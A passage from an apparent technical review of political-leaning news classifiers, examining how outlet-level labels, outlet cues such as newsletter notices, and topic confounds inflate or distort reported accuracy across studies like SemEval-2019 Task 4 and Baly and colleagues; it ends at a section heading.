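| Perfect reader | 70% | 100% |

A researcher who tested both against outlet labels and kept the one that scored higher would discard the perfect reader. Testing on 100,000 articles would only make the researcher more confident in this mistake.

The same thing happens in training. Suppose first that the errors were random, so that any neutral article had a 30% chance of getting the label "right", whoever published it. If the classifier gives neutral articles a probability *p* of being neutral, its average loss on them is

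$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

The share of correct labels is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where three in ten training labels are wrong. The classifier would still correctly answer "neutral". More data makes this result more reliable, because the chance that most of the neutral articles have the wrong label falls from 8% with 11 articles to far below 0.1% with 101.

In the example outlet, however, all 30 neutral articles have the label "right". The average loss on them is −ln(1−*p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0, so training pushes the classifier towards predicting "right" for all of them. Downloading ten times as many articles from the same outlet would add 270 neutral articles with the same wrong label.

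Adding outlets to the training data is more useful than adding articles. A neutral report on a court ruling would be labeled "left" in one newspaper and "right" in another, and a classifier that could not tell the newspapers apart would have to be uncertain about such reports. But if the text contains an outlet cue, meaning something that reveals who published it without indicating the publisher's politics, the classifier can use the cue to reproduce both labels, which training encourages because it lowers the loss.

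### Two kinds of label in one competition

In *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) describe the 2019 competition they organised on hyperpartisan news. Forty-two teams completed the task, which was to decide whether an article was hyperpartisan. The competition let researchers compare outlet labels directly with article labels.

For the large dataset, the organisers combined two lists of outlet ratings, one by journalists at BuzzFeed News and one by Media Bias/Fact Check. The lists covered several hundred outlets each and disagreed about only nine, which the organisers removed. They then collected 754,000 articles from 383 outlets, excluding outlets that neither focused on politics nor had a politics section. Half of the articles came from hyperpartisan outlets, split evenly between left and right. The near-perfect agreement between the lists makes the outlet ratings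 more credible, but it doesn't show that individual articles are labelled correctly, because each article took its label from its outlet.

For the small dataset, three people read each article and rated it from 1 (no hyperpartisan content) to 5 (extreme). The organisers dropped articles on which the annotators disagreed strongly or were unsure on average, which left 1,273. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.5. Alpha compares the disagreement observed between annotators (*D*<sub>o</sub>) with the disagreement expected by chance (*D*<sub>e</sub>):

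$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.5, the annotators disagreed half as much as they would have by chance, so these labels contain errors too. Unlike outlet labels, they come from several people judging the article itself, so some individual mistakes cancel out.

Each dataset had its own test set, 628 articles with article-level labels and 4,000 with outlet-level labels. No outlet appeared in both the training and test data of the same dataset, and guessing would be right half the time in either test. The teams, who named themselves after fictional journalists and similar characters, did very differently on the two:

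| Team | Article-level labels: rank | Accuracy | Outlet-level labels: rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | 1 | 82.2% | 8 | 64.3% |
| Dick Preston | 5 | 80.3% | 27 | 51.4% |
| Joseph Rouletabille | 21 | 72.5% | 2 | 68.0% |
| Tintin | 27 | 65.6% | 1 | 70.6% |
| Brenda Starr | 36 | 57.5% | 3 | 66.4% |

These are some of the largest changes, but across all 28 teams ranked on both tests, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.04. A team's rank against outlet labels was therefore almost useless for predicting its rank at recognising hyperpartisan articles.

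The order of the teams changed so much partly because most of them concentrated on the article-level test, while Tintin optimised for the outlet-level one. The article-level test was also easier in one respect, because it contained no articles on which the annotators had disagreed. That could explain why the best score was higher on that test, but not why the order changed.

Kiesel and colleagues suspect that the outlet labels were wrong for exactly the articles that would have been most useful in training. Hyperpartisan outlets have their own writing styles and print more hyperpartisan content, so a classifier can mistake the style for the content. Balanced reports from hyperpartisan outlets and one-sided attacks in mainstream newspapers could correct this confusion, because in both the outlet's style appears without its usual content. With outlet labels, however, the balanced reports count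 as hyperpartisan and the attacks do not, so both reinforce the confusion.

The organisers had expected the size of the large dataset to outweigh this problem. The team Bertha von Suttner found no way to benefit from the dataset, and Sally Smedley, in third place, used it only to pick out telling phrases. Three teams tried to clean it by training a model on the article-level labels, running it on the large dataset and discarding every article where the model's prediction differed from the outlet's label. They finished 6th, 11th and 16th in the article-level test. A model trained on a few hundred articles will misclassify some of the harder ones, so this method also discards correctly labelled articles. Kiesel and colleagues concluded that labelling more articles individually might be more worthwhile.

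### Dutch newspapers and their readers

The competition did not show how often the two kinds of label differ for the same article. *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019) provides the data to calculate this for 11 Dutch newspapers, all owned by DPG Media.

In a survey, 3,610 subscribers rated their own politics from extreme left (−2) to extreme right (+2), and the researchers scored each newspaper by its subscribers' average. *De Volkskrant* (−0.64), *Trouw* (−0.54) and *Het Parool* (−0.43) were furthest from zero, so they were treated as partisan and the other eight as non-partisan. This gave the researchers outlet-level labels for 103,812 articles.

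For the article-level labels, subscribers chose articles they had read in the previous day's paper and rated how biased they were. The researchers removed unreliable annotators, articles with fewer than three ratings and articles that at least half of the annotators found impossible to judge. They took a majority vote on the rest, which left 766 articles. Their published percentages for each newspaper give these totals:

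| | Readers: partisan | Readers: non-partisan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Partisan" newspapers | 115 | 312 | 427 |
| "Non-partisan" newspapers | 86 | 253 | 339 |

Readers judged 27% of articles in the first group and 25% in the second to be partisan. The outlet's label matched the readers' verdict for 368 articles (115 + 253), or 48%. Labelling every article "non-partisan" would have matched their verdict for 74%. Yeh and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.21 between how far a newspaper's score was from zero and its share of partisan articles.

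American outlet labels would probably do much better than this. All the newspapers were less than one point from zero on the audience scale, and Yeh and colleagues call their division into partisan and non-partisan papers "not very reliable." They note that professional editors review the articles and that the papers are often partisan only on certain topics.

The readers' labels were also unreliable. Their alpha was 0.18, meaning they disagreed 82% as much as they would have by chance, partly because the survey gave them little guidance. Random disagreement this large would hide some of any real difference between the two groups of newspapers. The ratings may also hide a difference because people rated articles from a newspaper they subscribed to. If left-leaning readers of *de Volkskrant* regard its left-leaning articles as fair, the most partisan newspaper would look no more partisan than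 the rest.

Yeh (2019), in *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested how the choice of label affects a classifier. Yeh trained classifiers on outlet-level and article-level labels from both the Dutch data and the 2019 competition, using several sets of text features so the result would not depend on one design. Training on article-level labels gave F1 scores about 10% higher on average. Training on outlet-level labels gave higher recall, but the classifiers also flagged more articles that were not partisan. One likely reason is that half of the articles in the outlet-labelled training data are labelled partisan, compared with 26% of those the Dutch readers judged, so the classifiers learned to use that label too often. Yeh recommends article-level labels for fully automatic systems and sees a use for outlet-level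 labels where missing a partisan article is worse than wrongly flagging one.

Jararweh and Mueen found a similar weakness in American news. They trained BERT on outlet labels and tested it on articles that judges had rated for Budak and colleagues' study. BERT agreed with the judges on 63% of the articles, compared with 52% for always choosing the most common label.

### Do annotators' own politics affect the labels?

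Article-level labels depend on the people who assign them. Adding annotators makes the labels more accurate if their mistakes are unrelated, but if most annotators share a political outlook that affects their judgement, their errors will lean the same way and adding more people like them will not help.

Several studies found that raters' own politics had little effect on their ratings. The ratings that Budak and colleagues collected were uncorrelated with the judges' party affiliation. In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (2019), liberal and conservative participants both rated left-leaning articles as slightly more biased than right-leaning ones, and whether an article matched their own views made almost no difference. Yeh and colleagues found no significant difference between political groups in the Netherlands, apart from an extreme-right group that called fewer articles partisan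 but supplied only 0.14% of the ratings, too few to support a conclusion.

Other evidence suggests that raters' politics do affect their ratings. Ganguly and colleagues include annotator neutrality among the assumptions that may not hold. *BiasLab* (2025), which introduces a dataset of human bias ratings, cites earlier research in which readers' perceptions of slant varied with their political orientation. In AllSides' 2023 blind survey, CNBC's ratings averaged −0.53 (Center) from the two left-leaning groups and −2.30 (Lean Left) from the two right-leaning groups.

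The studies asked different questions, which may explain some of the conflict. Budak and colleagues' judges rated how an article treated each party, which leaves little to disagree about in a dry report on a vote. AllSides' participants rated the bias of a whole outlet from a handful of excerpts, so their own idea of where the centre is can affect the rating more. The choice of articles also matters. *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* used articles that were not about strongly ideological issues, and the researchers acknowledge that politics might have had more influence if left-leaning and right-leaning articles had covered the same topic.

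A project with few annotators can check its labels against those of a politically balanced panel. Both expert raters in Braghieri and colleagues' study described themselves as weakly liberal. The researchers compared their model's scores with the ratings that Ad Fontes Media's politically mixed panels had given 512 articles, and found a correlation of 0.83. A high correlation does not rule out a bias shared by the two experts, because it would have been the same if they had placed every article half a point too far to the right. Comparing the midpoints of the two scales is a more useful check. Articles that the model placed at zero had an average Ad Fontes rating of −0.04, so there was no sign that the experts' politics had shifted the centre.

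## Do classifiers recognise the outlet instead of the politics?

Classifiers trained on outlet-level labels rely on recognising the outlet, often heavily, but nobody has established how much of their accuracy comes from it. Most of the evidence comes from the split comparison by Baly and colleagues and from experiments by Chun and colleagues. In those experiments, Chun and colleagues collected sentences that identify an outlet, such as newsletter notices, and added them to articles from other outlets to see whether the predicted leaning changed.

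### The same test articles with different training data

Baly and colleagues expected classifiers to recognise the outlet instead of the politics, because nearly every article in their dataset had the same label as its outlet. Before training, they deleted the authors' names and the outlet's name from each article, which removed the easiest clues to its source. They then tested two models on the same 1,200 articles, with and without other articles from the 12 test outlets in the training data. The models were BERT, which has 110 million adjustable weights, and an LSTM, a 1997 design that processes text one word at a time. Their LSTM had about 1.1 million weights.

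| | Accuracy with the 12 outlets in training | Accuracy without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 66.2% | 32.3% | 33.9 points |
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% | 43.1 points |
| Always the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% | – |

BERT beat the LSTM by almost 14 points on familiar outlets but by less than five on unfamiliar ones. Most of BERT's advantage therefore depended on training on other articles from the test outlets. Baly and colleagues cite an earlier study of propaganda detection in which the more powerful models also lost more accuracy on unfamiliar outlets.

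BERT's mistakes on unfamiliar outlets were also large ones. The paper reports the average distance between the predicted and the labelled class, where confusing left with centre counts as one step and confusing left with right counts as two. For BERT this was 0.90. If *a* is the share of one-step mistakes and *b* the share of two-step mistakes, then

$$a + b = 0.6325, \qquad a + 2b = 0.90$$

which gives *b* ≈ 0.27. BERT put about 27% of the articles at the opposite end of the scale from their label, roughly what random guessing would produce. With the 12 outlets in training, the same calculation gives 13%.

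In a side experiment, Baly and colleagues trained BERT to name an article's outlet from among the 73 in the dataset. It was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 10.2% for always naming the largest outlet. Its macro-F1 was only 59.7, so it did worse on outlets with few articles.

Suppose a program used these guesses to look up the outlet's label. Labels in this dataset match the outlet's 96.9% of the time, and a wrongly named outlet would still have the right leaning in perhaps a third of cases:

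$$0.801 \times 0.969 + 0.199 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.84$$

That is more than the 79.8% BERT scored on political leaning, so recognising outlets would be enough to explain BERT's score. But the researchers trained a separate copy of BERT to name outlets, so the result shows that the text contains enough information to identify the outlet, not that the leaning classifier used it.

A study of French news suggests that classifying articles from unfamiliar outlets is not generally a big problem, which makes the difficulty of doing so a less likely explanation for the drop. The classifier in *FrenchNews-7* (2026) sorts articles into seven newsroom desks, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on four outlets absent from its training data. *Le Monde* supplied 38% of the training articles, so the researchers worried that the classifier had learned the paper's style. They cut that share to the size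 of the next largest outlet's and found no sign that the classifier had depended on that style. Recognising the outlet is little help in naming the desk, because an outlet publishes articles from many desks. Subject matter is probably also easier to recognise from vocabulary than political leaning is, so the comparison doesn't show how much of BERT's 43-point drop came from outlet recognition.

### How much depends on the choice of outlets

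With 1,200 test articles, the usual 95% margin of error around BERT's 36.8% would be just under three points. That calculation treats the articles as independent, but they came from only 12 outlets. A classifier that mistakes one unfamiliar outlet for a conservative one will probably get most of its articles wrong together. If accuracy varied between outlets with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is an assumption because the paper gives no figures for single outlets, the margin would be

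$$2.2 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 16 \text{ points}$$

A drop of 43 points would still hold despite this, but the finding that BERT did worse than the baseline would not, because it rests on a difference of only five points from a single training run.

*Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (Kamal, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) is a later study that used a larger version of the dataset, with 37,554 articles from 389 outlets. Kamal and colleagues tested on a random 7% of the outlets, about 27, instead of picking them by hand. BERT scored 74.9% on a random split and 51.6% on the unfamiliar outlets. This drop of 23 points is about half the drop in the original study, and Kamal and colleagues credit their better result on unfamiliar outlets to small changes in BERT's settings.

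The paper by Kamal and colleagues also shows that a single training run can be misleading. When they replaced BERT with RoBERTa, accuracy on unfamiliar outlets was 36.1% and macro-F1 was 0.176. A model that gives every article the same label would get these scores, so the training had probably failed, and the result is weak evidence of how well RoBERTa can handle new outlets.

In *Disentangling Structure and Style*, Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of random variation in training from the effect of the choice of outlets. They first merged outlets belonging to the same company, such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)", which the dataset had counted as two. Otherwise, a classifier could be trained on one and tested on the other as if it were a new outlet. They then set up two test sets with 12 different outlets each and trained BERT 20 times.

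BERT's macro-F1 averaged 41.7 on the first set of outlets and 51.3 on the second. The standard deviation between training runs was 1.5 points on the first set and 1.1 on the second, so swapping one dozen outlets for another changed the score far more than retraining did. The difference between the sets stayed at 10 to 12 points whether BERT had 1,000 training articles or 21,900. Both scores are above the 33 or so expected from random guessing among equally common classes, so BERT had learned something that carried over to new outlets.

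These are not exact repetitions. Hong and colleagues found that the published data files differed considerably from the original paper's description, and rebalanced the data themselves. Still, the later results suggest that 36.8% is the low end of what BERT can do on new outlets. The much smaller drop that Boxell and colleagues found is also consistent with these results, because their labels did not come from the outlets.

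### Test labels that still describe the outlet

Holding outlets out of training changes what the classifier can learn, but not what the test labels mean. The baseline scores in Baly and colleagues suggest that most test articles were simply given their outlet's rating. The baseline's accuracy of 41.67% is 500 of 1,200 articles. Its average distance from the labels, 0.92, implies that about 400 articles were at the opposite end of the scale from its prediction and about 300 were in the centre. At 100 articles per outlet, these counts match five outlets on one side, four on the other and three in the centre, with every article given its outlet's rating. Many articles could have had a different label from their outlet's only if the differences roughly cancelled out.

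*Qbias* (2023), which introduces another dataset collected from AllSides, instead describes four expert annotators who tagged every article by the partisanship it expressed. AllSides says it rates outlets, which fits the totals above much better.

If the labels do follow the outlets, the test measures how well a classifier guesses an unfamiliar outlet's rating from one of its articles, and it counts correct judgements of atypical articles as errors. BERT's score of 36.8% could therefore understate how well it judges single articles. It could also overstate this if BERT matched some outlet ratings for the wrong reasons.

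Classifiers that don't use the article's text do surprisingly well on this test. Baly and colleagues collected the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 Twitter followers of each outlet and predicted an article's leaning from those alone. Accuracy on the 12 unfamiliar outlets was 62.7%, compared with 36.8% from the article's text. Combining the two raised it only to 63.1%. In the experiments by Kamal and colleagues, an outlet's Wikipedia page alone gave an accuracy of 56.2%, again higher than the articles' text, although its macro-F1 was lower. Follower descriptions and Wikipedia pages are the same for every article from an outlet, so they can't distinguish its left-leaning articles from the rest, and they work because the labels hardly vary within an outlet.

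### What outlet cues look like

Chun and colleagues wanted to know what in the text identifies the outlet. They took 27,327 articles from the same dataset, leaving out duplicates and articles of extreme length, and trained a model to name the outlet. The model covered the 24 outlets with at least 100 articles and was right 84% of the time.

They then scored each sentence by how much it contributed to the model's answer. The model represents a sentence as a vector with numbers *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on. If *y* is the model's score for the outlet, the sentence's contribution is

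$$\sum_j s_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j}$$

The derivative measures how strongly the outlet's score would react to a small change in each number. The researchers deleted the sentence with the highest contribution, ran the model again, deleted the next one, and continued until the model gave the outlet a probability below 10%. Finally, they grouped the deleted sentences by similarity, separately for each outlet, which produced an average of 17.6 groups per outlet. They sorted the patterns into three kinds:

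| Kind of outlet cue | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | "You can unsubscribe at any time." (Politico); a newsletter form with a test for robots (*The New York Times*); an offer of daily coronavirus news by email (Fox News) |
| Template | "Update at" followed by a time (NPR); a city name at the start of the article (*USA Today*) |
| Style | Two dashes in a row (Fox News); capitalised "On" and "To" (NPR); "Mr." (*The New York Times* and *The Washington Times*) |

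These examples have no obvious political content. "Mr." is typical of both a left-rated and a right-rated newspaper, so a classifier that associates it with either side will misclassify the other paper unless it has other clues. "Mr." is also not a sound basis for classifying a new outlet.

All of this remained in the articles after Baly and colleagues deleted the names of outlets and authors. Chun and colleagues point out that researchers could easily remove the notices and templates, though earlier projects had not done so. But habits of style run through the whole text, and nobody can delete all of them.

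### Two tests of trained classifiers

Chun and colleagues next trained six classifiers to predict leaning, on a random split. HLSTM and HAN build a vector for each sentence from its words, then one for the article from its sentences. GNN and TE combine the sentence vectors in different ways, but take them from a RoBERTa model that the researchers left unchanged. The other two, BERT and RoBERTa, process only the beginning of the article. All six are older and much smaller than current large language models.

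The researchers first used a probe, a small additional model trained to extract some property from a classifier's internal vectors. They removed the final layer, which predicts leaning, froze the rest of the classifier as it was after training on leaning, and trained a new final layer to predict the outlet.

For the second test, they added one sentence to the start of an article from an outlet with a different leaning and checked whether the classifier changed its prediction. The sentences came from nine outlets, the three largest in each class. Each was tried on 500 articles. The flip rate is the share of articles for which the prediction changed:

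| Classifier | Accuracy on leaning | Accuracy of the probe on the outlet | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLSTM | 78% | 54% | 44% |
| HAN | 83% | 60% | 35% |
| GNN | 82% | 55% | 53% |
| TE | 78% | 64% | 29% |
| BERT | 83% | 73% | 62% |
| RoBERTa | 87% | 78% | 57% |

The probe results are far higher than a leaning label alone could explain. If a classifier's vectors contained only the correct leaning, and the 24 outlets were equally large, the probe could do no better than name one outlet for each of the three leanings. It would then be right for 3 of the 24 outlets, or 12.5% of the articles. If some outlets were larger than others, that figure could rise somewhat, but not to 54%.

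### Does the classifier use what the probe finds?

The probe can't establish that the classifiers use outlet information to predict leaning, although Chun and colleagues conclude from it that they do. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the difference between information available in a model and information that affects its output as well established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that a model's vectors can contain leftovers from earlier processing that play no part in its decision.

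Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences. Tense could not help these models, because it was the same in every example. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

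Much of the information had come from pre-training. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same kind of model from random word vectors instead of pre-trained ones, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to 61%. Pre-training could also affect the outlet experiment, because four of the six classifiers contain BERT or RoBERTa. Either model might already have been able to distinguish the style of *The New York Times* from that of Fox News before it was trained on leaning. Running the probe on RoBERTa before that training would show how much the training added. If the result was also 78%, we could not learn anything from the probe about what the leaning labels had taught the classifier. Chun and colleagues do not report this comparison.

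HLSTM and HAN aren't built on a pre-trained language model, yet the probe still identified the outlet for 54% and 60% of articles, respectively, so pre-training doesn't fully explain the result. But Ravichander and colleagues also found that models sometimes retain properties they don't need even when they start from random word vectors, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers use information about the outlet.

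TE contained more information about the outlet than GNN but was less sensitive to outlet cues, although both work from the same RoBERTa sentence vectors. The probe was better at finding the outlet in TE (64%) than in GNN (55%), but added sentences changed only 29% of TE's predictions, compared with 53% of GNN's.

### Which added sentences count

Adding a sentence is a better test of whether a classifier uses a cue, because it shows how the prediction changes when the input does. But the published flip rates come only from the sentences that worked best. Chun and colleagues averaged the most effective half of whole sentences and templates, and the most effective 5% of style cues.

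For example, they tried 180 sentences with style cues from *The Hill*, a centre-rated outlet. The reported flip rate for BERT is 100%, so the top nine sentences each changed the prediction for every article. If the other 171 changed nothing, the average over all 180 would be 5%, so the published result only shows that the true average is between 5% and 100%. The averages in the table above therefore measure how badly a well-chosen sentence can mislead a classifier, not how often outlet cues decide its ordinary predictions.

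Another weakness of the style cues is that they are ordinary sentences from news articles, so a sentence that the researchers selected for its double dashes may also contain an attack on a Democratic senator. Choosing the 5% of cues that change the most predictions could favour such political sentences, and the classifier would then be responding to the politics instead of the style.

Newsletter notices and templates are more convincing evidence, because they contain little or no politics and the average covers the more effective half of them. For BERT, that average flip rate was 71% for sentences from *The New York Times* and 72% for those from Politico. Even if the other half of the *Times* sentences had no effect, the average over all of them would be about 35%. The rate was much lower for *The Washington Times* (15%) and *The Hill* (18%). Chun and colleagues suggest that the rates differ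 because some cues appear more often. One Politico cue appeared in about 250 articles, and one from *The Hill* in about 50.

Some predictions might have changed whatever sentence the researchers had added, because an article that begins with "You can unsubscribe at any time." looks odd, and the start of a news article usually contains its most important information. One could control for this by adding an equally out-of-place sentence that isn't tied to any outlet and subtracting its flip rate, but Chun and colleagues don't report doing so. The variation between outlets suggests that oddness isn't the whole explanation, because a notice from *The Washington Times* looks as strange as any other outlet's notice at the top of someone else's article. It would also help to know how many predictions moved towards the leaning of the outlet that supplied the sentence, which the averages don't show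 separately.

Despite these problems, I doubt a control would remove the effect for the most common notices, because a sentence about unsubscribing should not change a political judgement in most of the articles it is added to. The size of the effect across all outlet cues is much less certain.

### When an outlet's wording is political

A classifier that recognises the outlet may still be picking up its politics, because an outlet's habits include its political vocabulary. D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-Learning media bias*, trained a program to infer which newspaper had published an article from the frequency of different phrases alone. They used roughly a million articles from about a hundred newspapers and gave the program no political labels. The phrases that distinguished the newspapers included "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant". D'Alonzo and Tegmark could use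 such phrases to arrange the newspapers on a left-right scale that agreed well with human ratings.

A model's ability to name the outlet is therefore not evidence that it has ignored politics. BERT's 80% score at naming outlets could come from newsletter notices, partisan vocabulary, or both. Chun and colleagues accept that some outlet cues may contain useful political information, and that removing all of them could make a classifier worse.

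This reply is limited because D'Alonzo and Tegmark placed whole newspapers on the political spectrum, using about ten thousand articles each on average, rather than individual articles. A newspaper that prefers "illegal immigrant" may well be conservative, but its report on a flood won't contain the phrase, so a classifier that labels the report "right" must be relying on something else.

Researchers can also choose political wording without using the outlets, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did with speeches in Congress. Their list had 1,000 phrases, including "tax cut for the wealthiest" on the Democratic side, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) lists similar two-word phrases from Congress and counts them in local newspapers. Its phrases for 2005 to 2008 include "gun safety" and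 "assault weapon" on the Democratic side and "unborn child" on the Republican side. A newspaper's sign-up form can't get onto such a list, because no politician's speech contains it. A classifier trained on outlet-level labels lacks this protection, because both "unborn child" and the sign-up form can help it predict the label during training.

To find out which it uses, researchers need cases where the outlet and the political content point in different directions:

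| Test | If the classifier relies on outlet cues | If it relies on political content |
|---|---|---|
| Articles from outlets that are not in training, with article-level labels | Accuracy near the baseline | Accuracy well above the baseline |
| Left-leaning column in a right-rated outlet | Predicts "right" | Predicts "left" |
| Newsletter notice added to an unchanged article | Prediction often changes | Prediction stays the same |
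| Partisan phrases replaced by the other side's, outlet cues unchanged | Prediction stays the same | Prediction often changes |

The evidence so far covers only part of this table. Jararweh and Mueen's test against article-level labels is the closest to the first row. BERT beat the baseline there by 11 points, only slightly more than pure outlet recognition would predict. The sentence experiment covers the third row, but without the neutral control. The test in the fourth row would complement it, because a classifier could react to both newsletter notices and partisan phrases. Comparing the two flip rates would show which affects the classifier more.

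For the second row, outlets whose news and opinion sections have different AllSides ratings would be convenient to study. The two sections can share a newsletter notice and a style guide, so a classifier that recognised only the outlet would give both the same label and get one wrong. A classifier might still separate them by how often they use "I", which is more common in opinion pieces but reflects genre, not politics. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning columns within the same opinion section would avoid this problem, but someone would have to read and label the columns first.

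## Do classifiers learn the topic instead of the position?

A classifier can predict an article's label from its topic, just as it can from cues to the outlet, and holding outlets out of training doesn't prevent this. If it has learned to associate border crime with the right, it can label articles on that topic as right-leaning even when they come from a new outlet. Classifiers can do much worse on topics missing from their training data, but few experiments test whether they can tell left from right within a single topic.

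### How a topic predicts the label

Suppose right-rated outlets publish more about border crime and left-rated outlets publish more about climate. An invented collection of 200 articles could look like this:

| | Label: left | Label: right | Answer of a topic-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border crime | 20 | 80 | right |
| Climate | 80 | 20 | left |

The rule classifies 160 of the 200 articles correctly (80%), although it ignores what they argue. It labels every article about border crime "right", and would label even a column calling the fear of border crime exaggerated that way. Within that topic, it therefore classifies all the right-labelled articles correctly and none of the left-labelled ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80% for the whole collection but only 50% within each topic, the same as guessing.

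More accurate labels would not stop a classifier from relying on topic. If experts read every article and found that most pieces on border crime leaned right, a classifier that labeled every piece on that topic as right-leaning would still score well. Researchers can detect this reliance by scoring each topic separately, or by testing on a collection in which left and right are equally common within each topic.

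Broad topics may not help a classifier much with large general outlets, where Budak and colleagues found a clear difference only for scandals. If about 10 of 100 political articles from Fox News and 4 of 100 from *The New York Times* were on Democratic scandals, a rule that assigned those articles to Fox News and all others to the *Times* would be right for about 10 + 96 = 106 of 200, or 53%. Topic could be more useful with finer categories, or with sites that write about little except their opponents.

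### Experiments with style and topic

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) compared style with topic using 1,627 articles from seven weekdays shortly before the 2016 US presidential election. The articles came from three mainstream outlets, three hyperpartisan left-wing outlets and three hyperpartisan right-wing outlets. Each article's label was its outlet's orientation.

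One classifier used stylistic features, such as function words, parts of speech, readability scores and the share of quoted words. The other used counts of all words, which the researchers treated as a measure of topic. The training data included no articles from the test outlets.

| Task | Style | Word counts | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan or mainstream | 75% | 71% | 51% |
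| Left, right or mainstream | 60% | 64% | 51% |

Style was slightly better for detecting extreme articles and slightly worse for telling left from right. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the left-wing and right-wing articles were closer to each other in style than either group was to the mainstream, which may explain the difference.

The researchers also trained the classifiers without examples from one side. With no right-wing examples, the style classifier recognised 66% of right-wing articles as hyperpartisan, compared with 48% for word counts, but it also wrongly flagged 26% of mainstream articles, compared with 13% for word counts. Balanced accuracy was 70% for style and 67.5% for word counts. With no left-wing examples, word counts did better, at 73% compared with 70% for style. Most of the style classifier's apparent advantage therefore came from labelling articles as hyperpartisan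 more often.

Sánchez-Junquera, Rosso and colleagues (2021), in *Masking and Transformer-based Models for Hyperpartisanship Detection in News*, separated style from topic by hiding words in 1,555 of the same articles. They took the 500 most common English words as a rough marker of style. In one version of each article they kept only those words, and in the other they hid them and kept the rest:

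| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | after watching an argument between him |
| Style only | after ∗ an ∗ between him |
| Topic only | ∗ watching ∗ argument ∗ ∗ |

The researchers trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on five-character sequences from each version. Its macro-F1 on unfamiliar outlets was 0.70 with the full text, 0.66 with topic only and 0.57 with style only. BERT reached 0.86 using only the beginning of each unaltered article. They report no BERT results for the masked versions, so it's unclear which words BERT needed.

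Some of the most useful character sequences came from the candidates' names. Pieces of "Donald" indicated left-wing sites and pieces of "Hillary" indicated right-wing ones, probably because each side wrote a lot about the opposing candidate. A classifier could use this pattern to classify many articles from September 2016 without any information about what they said of either candidate, but the pattern would not help it tell a defence of Clinton from an attack on her.

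But some words left in the topic-only version can express a judgement as well as name a subject. For example, a fragment of "racist" or "racism" was among the sequences associated with the left in the full text, and neither word is common enough to be among the 500 masked words. The masking experiment therefore shows that less common words were more useful than common ones, but not whether they were useful because of the topic or the position. Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues recommend datasets with more topics and different periods, so that classifiers cannot rely on the topic.

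### New events and new topics

Another approach is to test a classifier on events absent from its training data. Chen, Stein and colleagues (2020) did this in *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions*. They used BASIL, a dataset of 300 articles on 100 events, with one article per event from each of Fox News, *The New York Times* and HuffPost. Annotators labelled each article individually. The researchers merged left and right into a single "biased" class, so their classifiers only had to separate biased articles from neutral ones.

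The best standard classifier beat the baseline by 10 points when articles on the same event could appear in both the training and test sets, but by one point when they could not. Chen and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned almost nothing without information about the event.

The test sets are too small to support this. Each had 60 articles, and the best classifier got 33 right in the first test and 32 in the second. Its lead over always answering "biased" shrank mainly because that baseline rose from 27 correct articles to 31. Always answering "neutral" would have matched the classifier's 33 in the first test, so that test also gives little sign that the classifier had learned anything.

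A method that first looked for biased sentences and then counted them did better on new events, classifying 40 of 60 articles correctly. The number of biased sentences should depend less on an article's subject than its words do. However, this was the best of 30 combinations of features and classifiers, so luck may have contributed.

In November 2026, *Beyond Ideological Similarity* (Chatterjee and Bauer, 2026) reported larger tests of RoBERTa on tweets labelled for ideology in twelve areas of politics, such as military force and diplomatic strategy. The tweets are useful here, even though they are not news articles, because their labels do not come from an outlet.

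| | Same areas in training | New areas |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| Left or right tweets given the opposite label | 33% | 62% |

Even when the training data included all twelve areas, macro-F1 within individual areas ranged from 17.6 to 49.4, below the overall 50.7. The invented table shows the same pattern. A class with very few tweets in one area can also lower that area's macro-F1, so the gap does not exactly measure how much the classifier relied on the topic.

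The drop on new areas could also occur because a classifier learned positions only for the topics in its training data. For example, it could learn that support for gun control is typical of the left and still have no basis for judging a tweet about military alliances. Poor results on a new topic therefore don't prove that the classifier ignored positions on the topics it was trained on.

The 62% is harder to explain this way, because guessing evenly among three classes would give only a third of these tweets the opposite label. Perhaps most tweets in the training areas leaned one way and most in the new areas leaned the other, and the classifier kept favoring the leaning that was more common in training.

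Chatterjee and Bauer also tested classifiers on news articles from AllSides, after balancing the three labels, equalising topic coverage and holding out the test outlets. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 34.4, and further training on a large news collection raised it to 38.6 at best. Guessing would give about 33. They call these results exploratory because they used the test labels to choose some settings. That would normally inflate scores, so it can't explain the low ones here. But they don't report the same test without equalised topics, so the unfamiliar outlets could be responsible for much of the failure.

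### Is there a position to learn within a topic?

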